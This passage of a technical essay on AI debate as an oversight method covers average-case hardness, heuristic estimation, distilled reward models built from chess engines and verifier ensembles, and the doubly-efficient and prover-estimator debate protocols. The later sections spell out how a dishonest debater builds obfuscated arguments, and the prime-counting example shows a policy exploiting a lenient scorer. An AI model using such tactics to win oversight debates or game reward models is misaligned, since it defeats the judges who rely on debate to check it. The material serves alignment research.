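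For example, if A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), its permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10, which is 3 modulo 7. If R has rows (2, 5) and (1, 3), the tables A + tR for t = 1, 2 and 3 have permanents 0, 5 and 4 modulo 7. The permanent of A + tR is a polynomial f(t) of degree at most two, so f(0), the permanent of A, equals 3f(1) − 3f(2) + f(3). This is 0 − 15 + 4 = −11, which is again 3 modulo 7. For tables with 100 rows, an algorithm that is right on 99.7% of random tables can find the permanent of every table this way, by repeating the procedure with new random R and taking the most common answer.

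A similar method works for PSPACE. One can turn a formula with "there exists" and "for every" into a polynomial by replacing "for every" with ab and "there exists" with 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), where a and b are the values when the quantified variable is 0 and 1. Extra steps keep the degree low. Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan used polynomials of this kind to construct a PSPACE-complete problem whose random instances are as hard as its worst ones. If PSPACE has no polynomial-size circuits, as most complexity theorists believe, then no polynomial-size network can solve nearly all of those instances correctly.

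But the random instances are artificial. A variable that could only be true or false in the original question might now have the value 48,113, and nobody would put such a question to a debate. The theorem shows that a reward model can't approximate every possible V on every distribution, but not that questions about software or economic policy are hard.

No comparable result is known for NP. Andrej Bogdanov and Luca Trevisan showed in 2006 that the polynomial hierarchy would collapse if a procedure like Lipton's, which fixes all its random questions in advance, linked the worst case of an NP-complete problem to the average case of a problem in NP. Average-case hardness in NP therefore usually rests on separate assumptions, such as those behind the pseudorandom functions that no training method can learn from examples.

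### Why solvers succeed

Programs often solve large instances of problems that are hard in theory. SAT is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers handle formulas with more than a million variables from hardware and software verification. This supports Lechner and colleagues' suggestion that when a system seems to solve a hard problem, it has learned something about the instances that occur in nature.

These formulas describe circuits and programs that engineers designed. They tend to consist of loosely connected parts, and setting a few variables often determines many others. Developers also tune their solvers on formulas of this kind. The same solvers can fail on much smaller formulas that lack such structure or have the wrong kind. For example, a formula with just 210 variables can express the obviously false claim that 15 pigeons can each have their own hole when there are only 14. But Armin Haken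 proved in 1985 that the number of steps needed to refute such claims in resolution, the style of proof that standard solvers produce, grows exponentially with the number of holes.

Random formulas also show that knowing an answer is right can be much harder than being right most of the time. A large random formula with three variables per clause and ten clauses per variable is almost always unsatisfiable, so a scorer that always answers "unsatisfiable" is almost always right. Uriel Feige hypothesized in 2002 that no polynomial-time algorithm can reject most random formulas with a fixed number of clauses per variable without ever rejecting a satisfiable one. If he is right, any fast scorer that avoids false rejections must abstain on a large share of these formulas.

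The success of SAT solvers is therefore good evidence about verification problems but weak evidence about anything else. A reward model might do well on ordinary questions for similar reasons, but developers would have to test it on the kinds of questions it will face.

### Estimating what is too expensive to check

A scorer could also give each claim a probability. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on AI safety theory, hope to find general methods for estimating quantities that take too much computation to calculate. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) builds on the way mathematicians often treat two quantities as independent until someone gives a reason to think otherwise. For example, li(x) estimates the number of primes up to x by treating each number t as prime with probability 1/ln t.

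Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm, called a *heuristic estimator*, that estimates the value of a mathematical expression from arguments about it and revises the estimate as it receives more arguments. They list properties an estimator should have and report that no existing candidate has them all. Their main open question is whether any estimator can accept the intuitively valid arguments without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If its estimates were too high for some recognizable type of expression, it should already have lowered them.

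For a reward model, this would mean giving probabilities that are right on average without calculating V. Those probabilities may still contain too little information to train a policy. If a scorer can use only the estimate li(10¹⁹), tens of millions of exact counts are about equally likely, so it should give each a tiny probability. The true count and a false count one higher would then get almost the same score, so training would not teach the policy to choose the true one.

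Since 2025 the Alignment Research Center has compared its methods with random sampling. Its *Competing with sampling* conjectures that whenever sampling can estimate a network's average output, some method that reasons from the network's structure can do at least as well in the same time, given a suitable explanation of that structure. For example, suppose a network produces a catastrophic output only when three independent conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. Sampling would need about 10¹⁸ runs to estimate the risk, while estimating each condition's probability separately and multiplying the results would take about three million.

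In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) give an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple networks with random weights without running them on any examples. It starts with a statistical description of the inputs, mainly averages, correlations and higher-order versions of these, and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes it. They prove that, for a fixed number of layers and certain activation functions, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor of the network's width, provided the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high.

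In experiments with networks 256 units wide, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling at the most detailed setting. The method was particularly good at estimating the probability of rare events. Using about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs, it estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, while that many runs would usually produce no such event.

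Wu and colleagues also tried the method on distillation. They trained a small network to match a random one twice as wide, using a calculated estimate of their average disagreement instead of examples. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary distillation. They suggest the estimates may have become less reliable as the small network's weights stopped being random.

Trained networks are a serious obstacle. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny trained networks, some of which find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The researchers think they more or less understand one with 32 parameters, but they don't fully understand one with 432 parameters, which is right 95.3% of the time. They say that estimating the accuracy of most of the larger networks as efficiently as sampling does would be a "major research breakthrough". The Center's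 *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that roughly match sampling on several other problems, such as counting the solutions of random SAT formulas, but fall further behind on random permanents. These are again random instances, with no learned structure to explain.

Even a full proof of the center's conjecture would not show how to estimate V, because sampling estimates averages over random debates, and these don't reveal the best move at every turn, on which V depends. The conjecture applies more directly to how often one trained debater would beat another. Wu and colleagues call it bold because it implies, for example, that one could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. But under the conjecture, the method need only match sampling in the same amount of time, so a reward model might need as much computation as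 running the debates. To save computation, the method would have to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which the researchers expect but have not shown.

The center hopes that an algorithm can build the explanation during training, in about the time training takes. Its estimator would use the explanation without checking it. Skipping the check is reasonable if developers control the algorithm, but not if a debater with an interest in the result controls it.

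### Guarantees that depend on the distribution

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has one debater assign probabilities to the other's subclaims. The paper proves that, under certain conditions on the arguments, training that reaches an equilibrium produces correct answers with probability above 1 − 5ε, which is more than 95% when ε = 1%. But this probability is over questions drawn from a particular distribution μ, and the theorem doesn't identify which questions may get wrong answers.

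An average-case guarantee carries over to new questions only if their distribution is close enough to μ. If no question becomes more than k times as likely as it was under μ, the error rate grows at most k-fold. For k = 1,000, an error rate of one in a million rises to at most one in a thousand, but the bound is useless for much larger k.

Suppose a scorer accepts any claimed number of primes below 10¹⁹ that is within 200 million of the logarithmic integral li(10¹⁹). It would misjudge only about four in ten billion claims drawn at random from the whole numbers below 10¹⁸. But if a policy always answered with li(10¹⁹) rounded to a whole number, the scorer would accept that wrong answer every time.

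## Experiments that compress expensive evaluation into a single network

Several research groups have each trained a single network to reproduce the scores of a much slower evaluator, called the teacher. Their results indicate how good a fast approximation can be on ordinary inputs. None of the teachers was a debate or a tree of questions. Chess engines come closest, because the value of a chess position, like a full-tree verdict, depends on best play by two opponents.

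### Chess on an n-by-n board and on the ordinary one

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein studied chess on an n-by-n board, with more pieces as the board grows. They proved that deciding whether White can force a win from a given position is among the hardest problems in EXP, so no polynomial-time algorithm can evaluate every position on every size of board. Their proof relies on games that can last exponentially many moves. If a rule ended each game after polynomially many moves, the problem would be in PSPACE, like turn-limited Go.

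None of this applies to chess on the 8-by-8 board, which has a finite number of legal positions, about 5 × 10⁴⁴ by a common estimate. A table of their outcomes (win, draw or loss) would give the result of any position in constant time, but it would be too large to store. A network with a trillion 16-bit parameters could store about 10¹³ outcomes, which covers one position in 5 × 10³¹. A network that plays well must therefore rely on patterns, and experiments are needed to measure how reliable those patterns are.

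### Students of Stockfish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used the chess engine Stockfish 16 as the teacher in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. Stockfish searches through possible continuations and applies a small, fast network to the positions it reaches. The researchers took 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and ran Stockfish for 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position to estimate the chance of winning after that move. This produced 15.3 billion estimates and took about 24 years of processing time, spread over many machines.

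The students were transformers with 9, 136 and 270 million parameters. Each student reads a chess position and a move and outputs a chance of winning in one pass. To play, a program uses the student to score every legal move, usually about 30, and picks the one with the highest score. The students' input is like that of a reward model that sees only a question and a proposed answer. Their labels come from 50-millisecond Stockfish evaluations, which do not always match the outcome under perfect play.

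Ruoss and colleagues tested the students on 10,000 chess puzzles, each of which requires finding an entire winning sequence. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the students can't have memorized most of the answers. They also held a tournament among the students and several other programs, including Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero.

| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
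|---|---|---|
| Student, 9 million parameters | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Student, 136 million | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Student, 270 million | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per legal move (the teacher) | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela's value network without search | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela with 400 search simulations | 2858 | 99.6% |

The largest student solved almost as many puzzles as its teacher, but it failed on 23 times as many. Stockfish was rated 412 points higher, which implies that it would score about 91% in a match between them. Larger students did better, with diminishing returns. Going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 rating points, and doubling the size again added 40. Ruoss and colleagues consider it unclear whether further scaling would close the gap. In tests on small students with a fixed number of parameters, adding layers helped up to about 16. A network with 32 layers did slightly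 worse, though it also had to be narrower.

Two of the students' weaknesses come from their labels and inputs, not from network size. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves instead of a score, and Ruoss and colleagues recorded all such positions as a 100% chance of winning. A student therefore can't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and it sometimes switches between winning plans until the game is drawn or lost. The students' input is also only the current position, so they can't tell when a move would cause a draw by repeating a position for the third time. A reward model would have similar trouble if its labels merged outcomes that mattered or its input left out something the judge had seen.

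On Lichess, the largest student reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. Humans may resign lost positions where programs would play on, and programs may punish the student's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. The two groups' ratings are also hard to compare. The student also had some help in these games. When its top five moves all scored above 99%, the researchers checked the position with Stockfish and, if it agreed, played Stockfish's choice.

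The student may not do less computation than its teacher. Ruoss and colleagues describe their networks as impractically slow for computer chess tournaments. The largest needs about 43 billion operations to score one move, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter for each input token. That is probably more than a single processor core performs in 50 milliseconds. Distillation here turned a long sequence of search steps into a few layers of parallel work, which is useful on parallel hardware even if it doesn't reduce the total computation.

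The form of the labels also affected the result. The students choose among 128 ranges of winning chances rather than predicting one number, and the training label spreads some probability to neighbouring ranges. *Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues, 2024) reports a 70% improvement from this method over ordinary regression for the 270-million-parameter student. The 70% refers to the gap between the student and Stockfish, not to the student's playing strength. In Ruoss and colleagues' tests on small students, the method raised puzzle accuracy from 80.8% to 82.0%, and their main results already include it.

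### Later chess networks

Part of the remaining gap came from the choice of network. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) point out that the 2024 students processed the board as a single line of squares and paid least attention to pairs of squares far apart on that line. Opposite corners are such a pair, although a bishop can move between them in one turn. Their design treats the board as a grid and adapts its attention to the position. It made Leela more than 100 rating points stronger when used with search. Ruoss and colleagues note that an earlier version of this design also outperformed their students at similar sizes while using less computation.

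Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, studied a released Leela network of this design, which learned to predict how often Leela's search would examine each move. Using a single pass per move, the network solves 93.9% of 100,000 puzzles but only 77% of the positions with a forced mate in four, where the answer depends on one long line of play. A deep debate is closer to these positions than to the average puzzle, because its verdict may depend on a single leaf.

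In 71% of its failures, the network ranked the right move second. Miłosz and colleagues cite a study of a smaller, related network that often found the winning move in its middle layers and then replaced it with a safer one in the last. They suggest that such errors occur because the network learned to imitate a search, and the moves a search examines most are not always the best for a player who can't search. About two thousand steps of further training by self-play raised puzzle accuracy to 94.9% and mate-in-four accuracy to 81%. Nearly all the gains were on near misses, and the training recovered no puzzle whose solution had started with a probability below about 5%. Better training can therefore fix some of a distilled network's errors, but these results don't establish whether it could fix the rest.

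Puzzle scores also don't reliably predict playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained the network on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains in their study but lost roughly 260 rating points in play. A developer who judged a distilled evaluator by its accuracy on hard test cases could similarly overestimate its overall quality.

Several papers describe these networks as playing at grandmaster level. Miłosz and colleagues avoid the term because the evidence comes from fast online games and matches between programs, and nobody has tested the networks in games with long time limits. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports five wins in five games against one player rated above 2100, which is well below grandmaster strength. The strongest engines still use search, and *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) quotes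 April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, on a scale that can't be compared directly with the ratings above.

### An ensemble of verifiers in one small network

In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) distilled an evaluator that judges something closer to what a reward model judges. The evaluator, Weaver, combines 33 existing reward models and language-model judges. A language model with 70 billion parameters writes 100 responses to each question, each of the 33 verifiers scores every response, and Weaver picks the response it rates most likely to be correct. Average accuracy on four sets of science, mathematics and general-knowledge questions was 87.7% with Weaver, compared with 68.4% when the model's first response was used. A perfect verifier choosing among the same responses would have reached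 91.9%.

Weaver gives more weight to the more accurate verifiers, and it estimates their accuracy mainly from how often they agree. Suppose three verifiers make independent mistakes, and each is equally reliable on right and wrong responses. If the first and second agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%, then their accuracies must be 90%, 80% and 70%, provided all three are above 50%. Weaver uses a more general version of this calculation, along with correct answers to 1% of the questions.

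The student is a network of about 400 million parameters that takes a question and a response and predicts Weaver's probability that the response is correct. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that it keeps 98.2% of Weaver's performance (98.7% in their abstract). That figure overstates the student's success because it is a share of total accuracy, and always taking the first response, with no verifier, would keep 84% of Weaver's accuracy on their MATH500 problems. The last column of this table gives the share of Weaver's *improvement* over the first response that the student kept.

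| Questions | First response | Student, 5% of data | Student, 80% of data | Weaver | Improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 78.0% | 78.4% | 91.4% | 93.4% | 87% |
| GPQA Diamond | 42.9% | 42.6% | 71.8% | 73.2% | 95% |
| MMLU College | 82.6% | 83.5% | 93.1% | 94.9% | 85% |
| MMLU Pro | 69.9% | 69.2% | 87.8% | 90.2% | 88% |

Keeping 85% to 95% of the improvement is impressive for a network this small, but the student needed a lot of training data from the same set of questions it would be tested on. Trained on 5% of the data, it did little or no better than taking the first response. Trained on 50%, it scored 63.1% on GPQA Diamond, a collection of difficult science questions, and training on 80% added almost nine points. The experiment shows that a small network can learn to verify answers to questions much like those it trained on, but it gives little reason to expect the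 same on unfamiliar ones.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report compute figures that appear to conflict. For 100 responses to one question, they give 35.35 exaFLOPs with the full set of verifiers (one exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations) and 1.01 with the student. That is a reduction of 97.1%, yet they report 99.97%. The figures are consistent if both totals include the compute used to write the responses and the 99.97% refers to verification alone. They report that the student uses 0.57% as much compute as writing the responses, or about 0.006 exaFLOPs. The verifiers it replaces would then use about 34.3, and the reduction in verification compute would be 99.98%, close to the reported 99.97%. In another comparison, which explicitly includes writing the responses, they report a total reduction of 97.3%.

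Distilling Weaver is also easier than distilling a search. Its 33 verifiers run in parallel on the same question and response, and a simple formula combines their outputs, so the ensemble amounts to a large network of moderate depth. The student has to perform, with a smaller network, a task that networks already perform in a few passes. Weaver's distillation is therefore good evidence that a reward model can imitate a judge or a panel of judges, but much weaker evidence that it can imitate full-tree verdicts, which may depend on a long chain of moves and replies.

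A student can also inherit its teacher's errors. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces a successor to Weaver that needs no labelled examples and makes weaker assumptions about independence. Both methods were tested on responses from a stronger model to 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. Weaver chose a correct response 51.2% of the time, slightly below random selection (52.1%), while FUSE reached 54.3%. Weaver also did worse than a plain average of the verifiers on a mixture of five benchmarks, particularly when its labelled examples came from only one of them.

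Lee and colleagues suggest that one could distill FUSE to avoid running so many verifiers, though they did not do so themselves. They warn that any fixed student would be vulnerable to a change in the questions. A distilled student would lose FUSE's ability to recalculate how much to trust each verifier for every new question, using the pattern of scores across that question's responses.

### From written reasoning to direct answers

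A language model that writes out its reasoning before answering can also be used to train a student, often the same model, to give the final answer immediately. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained a model to write out every step of a calculation, then kept training it as they removed the steps a few at a time, until only the answer remained. GPT-2 Small, which has just over 100 million parameters, learned to multiply two nine-digit numbers this way with up to 99% accuracy. With ordinary training on questions and answers, it could not get beyond four-digit numbers.

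Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the known limits on a single pass through a transformer don't rule this out. The difficulty was in training, as with parity, and temporarily labeling the intermediate steps solved it. Unlike the networks that Wies and colleagues trained on parity, the finished model writes only the answer. A reward model might learn from debates in a similar way if developers first showed it whole transcripts and then removed them piece by piece. The multiplication result makes this worth trying, but a debate tree doesn't have the short, fixed sequence of steps that nine-digit multiplication has.

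The same method worked less well on grade-school math word problems. The model Mistral 7B answered just over half of them correctly without writing any steps, well below its accuracy when it wrote them out. In the same year, Ping Yu and colleagues at Meta tried to distill several ways of using extra computation into direct answers. They succeeded with a procedure for judging responses, in which a model draws up criteria, scores the responses on each and merges the results. They failed with step-by-step reasoning on the grade-school problems, which require a sequence of calculations that differs from one problem to the next. The success with judging is encouraging for reward models that imitate a careful judge.

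*Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) finds a similar contrast between familiar and unfamiliar tasks without training a student. Language models evaluated chains of logical operations. They handled standard operators directly but needed 2.4 times as many tokens to reach the same accuracy with invented ones. In 17 of the 19 errors that Claude Sonnet 4 made on chains of mixed operators, the model reasoned correctly but stated the wrong answer. A student trained only on the final answers would copy such errors, even though the teacher's reasoning contained the correct result.

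In chess, predicting future moves can serve as a kind of written reasoning. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) trained a network to predict the next move and the moves likely to follow it. The network was rated 653 points higher than one that predicted only the next move, and it chose Stockfish's preferred move 19 percentage points more often. But it has to generate the future moves every time it chooses a move, so it still does some of the computation that networks trained to imitate Stockfish avoid.

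### Choosing and training with the students' scores

These experiments mostly used the distilled scores to choose among a fixed set of options. The students of Stockfish ranked about 30 legal moves, and Weaver's student ranked 100 responses from a model that was never trained on the student's scores. Saad-Falcon and colleagues mention using Weaver to train language models only as future work. Ruoss and colleagues say they can't rule out that opponents would find weaknesses in their student by playing it repeatedly.

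Search puts more pressure on an evaluator because it looks for lines of play that the evaluator scores highly. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) distilled a chess network into a much smaller one and tested it with different amounts of search. Increasing the search from 10,000 to 100,000 positions per move raised the student's rating from 2,697 to 2,873, so more optimization against its output still produced better play. But the extra search didn't make up for the strength lost in distillation, since the teacher reached about 3,114 with the smaller search and 3,251 with the larger.

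Chess is a favourable case because the opponent's best replies expose many bad moves and the rules determine the result of a finished game exactly. A policy trained on a reward model may get neither kind of correction. The self-play experiments of Miłosz and colleagues come closest to that situation. Their network played against itself and favoured moves that improved its own estimate of the result, while continuing to update that estimate. With nothing to keep it near its original behaviour, it settled on a single opening line. It became better at short mates, but its chance of playing out a complete mate in five fell to 7% of the original value. Adding a penalty for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising prevented this loss.

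The collapse may have little to do with errors in the scores, since this type of training can drive a policy toward a few moves even when the rewards are accurate. The experiment also kept correcting the evaluator during training, whereas a developer might use a reward model that stays fixed. None of the chess or verifier experiments trained a policy against a fixed distilled student.

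## Obfuscated arguments: false claims whose flaw no debater can locate

Even a perfectly trained reward model only reproduces its training labels, and debate can produce wrong labels even when both debaters know the right answer. The theorem that debate decides PSPACE assumes that the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument. An honest debater limited to polynomial time may know that its opponent's conclusion is false without knowing which step to challenge.

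A debater can know that a claim is false without being able to find the flaw in a particular argument for it. The Miller–Rabin test, for example, can show in well under a second that a number with several hundred digits isn't prime, but it doesn't find the factors. If the number is the product of two large random primes, factoring it is so hard that RSA encryption relies on that difficulty for its security. Suppose Alice argues that such a number is prime because each of many ranges contains no factor. Bob knows she is wrong, but he would have to factor the number to show where her argument fails. An argument like Alice's, with a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, is called an *obfuscated argument*.

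### Debates between people

Barnes and Christiano encountered this problem while testing debate with human debaters and judges, as they describe in *Debate update* (2020). The debaters argued about physics problems. The judges had passed a critical reasoning test but had got at least one easy physics question wrong, so they could follow an argument but not answer the question themselves.

The researchers had already found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, but they found none for obfuscated arguments. They made debaters state explicit claims to stop evasive answers. To stop a debater from changing what they meant by a word, they let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

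A dishonest debater can build an obfuscated argument by repeating a few steps. He picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He asserts the subclaim, argues that it supports his answer, and then defends both statements in the same way. After many repetitions, he is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that he can easily support a false conclusion.

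Barnes and Christiano wrote out argument trees of this kind for problems about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. They saw no easy way to find the flaws except by checking every node, and at the early branches they couldn't tell which half of the tree contained the mistake. Honest arguments weren't clearly different from the flawed ones. An honest tree had around 30 nodes with less than half of it written out. The two sides' probabilities for a leaf differed by at most about four percentage points, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

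In formal logic, a debater can defend a false claim F by picking a statement A whose truth nobody knows and asserting "A" and "A implies F". Together these prove F, and exactly one of them is false. To defend any statement X in the argument, the debater picks another unknown statement B and asserts "B implies X" and "(B implies X) implies X". Both are true if X is true, but if X is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on B. Ten rounds of this produce 1,024 statements. Exactly one is false, and each is equally likely to be it.

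The physics evidence is informal. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws in these trees, they were told that nobody had tested this systematically. Barnes later acknowledged that the recipe may also fail against debaters with the right kind of knowledge.

### One false step in a thousand

Barnes and Christiano's cryptographic example is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater reports that the number fails a primality test, so it is composite, and proves that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some X and none above it. The honest debater can only reply that at least one of these claims must be false.

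Suppose Alice divides the numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048 into 1,000 ranges, chosen so that each seems equally likely to contain a factor, and claims that none does. Exactly one of RSA-2048's two prime factors is below the square root, so exactly one subclaim is false. If Bob challenges a range at random and the judge can settle what it contains, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of catching Alice. He would need 693 debates for an even chance of catching her at least once, and about 3,000 for a 95% chance. But each range is still far too large to check, so Alice would divide the challenged range again. If she splits it into 1,000 pieces, Bob's chance falls to one in a million.

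An honest argument might also have 1,000 steps, all of them true, so any step the opponent challenges will hold up. A randomly chosen step of an obfuscated argument also holds up 999 times in 1,000. If a judge initially thinks the two cases are equally likely, seeing one random step hold up raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.025%. Saying that he knows there is a flaw somewhere doesn't help Bob, because a dishonest opponent can say the same about a sound argument.

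In the RSA-2048 example, the honest debater may be able to respond by explaining to the judge that finding a factor is much harder than finding a mistake in the proof of a primality test. Failing to find a flaw is therefore much weaker evidence that the argument is sound in the factoring case than in the primality case. For this reason, Barnes and Christiano don't expect the example to defeat debate in practice. They worry more about cases like the physics problems, where an expert may distrust an argument because of long experience that she can't translate into reasons a layperson could check.

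Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters run in polynomial time, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions in MA, a class like NP except that the checker may toss coins and sometimes err. MA is probably much smaller than PSPACE, and its proofs must be short enough to write out in full. They add that if debaters can write out the whole argument, one could skip the debate and run a model trained to imitate the human over every step.

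### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, require the debater to write out the whole argument but reduce how much of it a human has to check. They model human judgment as an *oracle*, a function O that takes a question of l bits and returns yes or no in a single step. Nobody has a formula for O, so the only way to learn its answer is to ask. The standard methods by which a single prover can convince a fast verifier of any result in PSPACE fail for computations that consult such a black box, but competition between two provers still works.

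Suppose that answering a question takes T steps, some of which ask for a human judgment. The protocol then has three moves:

1. Alice writes out all T steps, including her predictions of what the human would say.
2. Bob points to a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, putting at most one question to a human, and Alice wins if it is correct.

For a computation of T steps, the honest debater needs time of order T log T, and the judge needs time of order l log T and a constant number of human judgments. Bob can find any error by going through the T steps, so he doesn't need the unlimited computation that the later results on query complexity assume. The honest debater wins even against an opponent with unlimited computation. The judge must be able to read selected parts of the transcript and question separate copies of the debaters. If the judge can't do this, Alice can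 state the full contents of the computation's memory at its midpoint and let Bob choose which half to dispute, and they can repeat this until one step remains. The judge's time then grows as S log T, where S is the size of the memory.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend the protocol to random oracles. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study, predicting that three-quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

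Small errors in such predictions could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore assumes that if every human answer's probability changes by at most δ, the final result's probability changes by less than Kδ. The number of human judgments grows as K². K can be independent of T, but in the worst case it is of order T and the protocol saves no human judgments. The constants are also large. Even for K = 1, the published protocol uses about 20 million samples to measure the disputed probability to within one part in 600. That number was presumably chosen to make the proof simple, and a practical version could use far fewer samples.

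The honest debater must predict human judgment accurately at every step and produce an argument that a person could in principle check from start to finish. For a legal contract, this means justifying every passage. An AI might find the answer much faster with learned heuristics that no person can check directly. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) models these heuristics as a second oracle, which can also answer "I don't know".

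If an answer takes 1,000 heuristic steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that a person could check, the full argument has a million steps. Alice can reduce this to 2,000 by expanding only the heuristic step that Bob disputes, but this works only if Bob can tell which step to dispute. If the heuristics return "I don't know" on all 1,000 questions, Alice can still assert an answer to each, with one of them wrong. Bob then can't tell which answer to dispute without expanding the argument to its full million steps.

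The 2024 post suggests a way for Bob to expose such bluffing. He multiplies two primes and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a given range. If the copy wrongly says no, Bob can prove the error because he knows the factors. If it says it can't tell, Alice probably had no basis for her original claims either. But Bob must be able to make solved problems that look just like those in the debate. Making even one solved example is hard for the proof-of-work puzzles that some cryptocurrencies use. The researchers also say they don't know how to define "similar problems" precisely enough to make this protocol work.

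### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* changes Bob's job. He no longer has to find the false step, only to give reasonable probabilities. In the corrected version from July 2026, the protocol works as follows:

1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and breaks the claim into q subclaims.
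3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, and a random draw selects one combination.
4. If the combination makes the main claim more or less likely than Bob first said, Alice gains or loses according to whether she named the right direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim and the process repeats, starting from Bob's probability for it.
6. After d levels of subclaims, the human judge decides whether the last one is true, and this verdict replaces the random draw.

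With k levels left, Alice's reward is

ρ⁻ᵏ · a · (m − p).

The value of a is +1 if Alice said Bob's probability p was too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The value of m is 1 if the draw (or, at the end, the human's judgment) makes the claim true, and 0 otherwise. ρ sets how fast the stakes grow from round to round. At the start, Alice also receives a small reward of ρ^(−(d+1)) if a draw from Bob's first probability matches her answer. Bob receives the negative of her total.

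In the example with 1,000 ranges, Bob says the main claim is certainly false, exactly one subclaim is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. Every combination he allows makes the main claim false, so the first check finds no inconsistency. Alice then picks a subclaim and says the 99.9% chance Bob gave it of being true is too low. If the judge could check it, she would gain 0.001 with probability 0.999 and lose 0.999 with probability 0.001. Her average gain would therefore be zero, whereas hiding the error won her 99.9% of the earlier debates.

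Alice would have to know something about the flaw that Bob doesn't to benefit from it. The theorem rules this out by letting Bob use Alice's abilities. Geoffrey Irving said in the online discussion that this corresponds to using the same or similar models for both roles, and that a much stronger Alice could make arguments Bob can't defend against.

The proof shows that Bob can always find probabilities that Alice can't distinguish from the truth. It starts by giving every combination equal probability. Whenever a test Alice could run shows an average difference of more than δ between Bob's probabilities and the truth, the proof adjusts Bob's probabilities to reduce the difference. A standard result on gradient descent limits the number of corrections to the order of 2^q/δ². But each correction uses the true answers, which are infeasible to compute. The proof therefore shows that a reasonably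 small circuit for Bob exists, but it doesn't provide a way to train one.

The main theorem has two parts. Questions of length n come from a distribution μ, and L(x) is the correct answer to question x.

- **Completeness.** Suppose Alice can correctly answer every subclaim in her argument on all but a share γ of questions, and the argument is stable on all but a share γ. Then she has a strategy that earns at least ρ^(−(d+1)) in expectation on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions, whatever Bob does.
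- **Soundness.** For every strategy of Alice's and every η > 0, there is a Bob with a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²) that limits her average payoff to Pr[A(x) = L(x)] · ρ^(−(d+1)) + η, where A(x) is her answer.

Alice's maximum average payoff thus falls in proportion to how often she answers wrongly. Soundness holds even when her argument isn't stable, so the stability assumption only affects whether honest arguments succeed. Bob has to respond well to Alice's current strategy, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times for each update to Alice.

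### Which honest arguments are stable

An argument is *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that a majority do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If each of them has a 1% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 4.

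A single false step invalidates a proof. If an argument has q steps that must all be true, ρ is q. If Bob gives an honest 1,000-step argument the same probabilities as before, Alice can pick any step, claim that its 99.9% is too low, and earn 0.001 more than she would by lying. When Bob challenges steps at random, her chance of winning is also 0.001 higher if she is honest. For arguments like this, the new protocol doesn't reduce the number of debates needed to tell honest arguments from dishonest ones.

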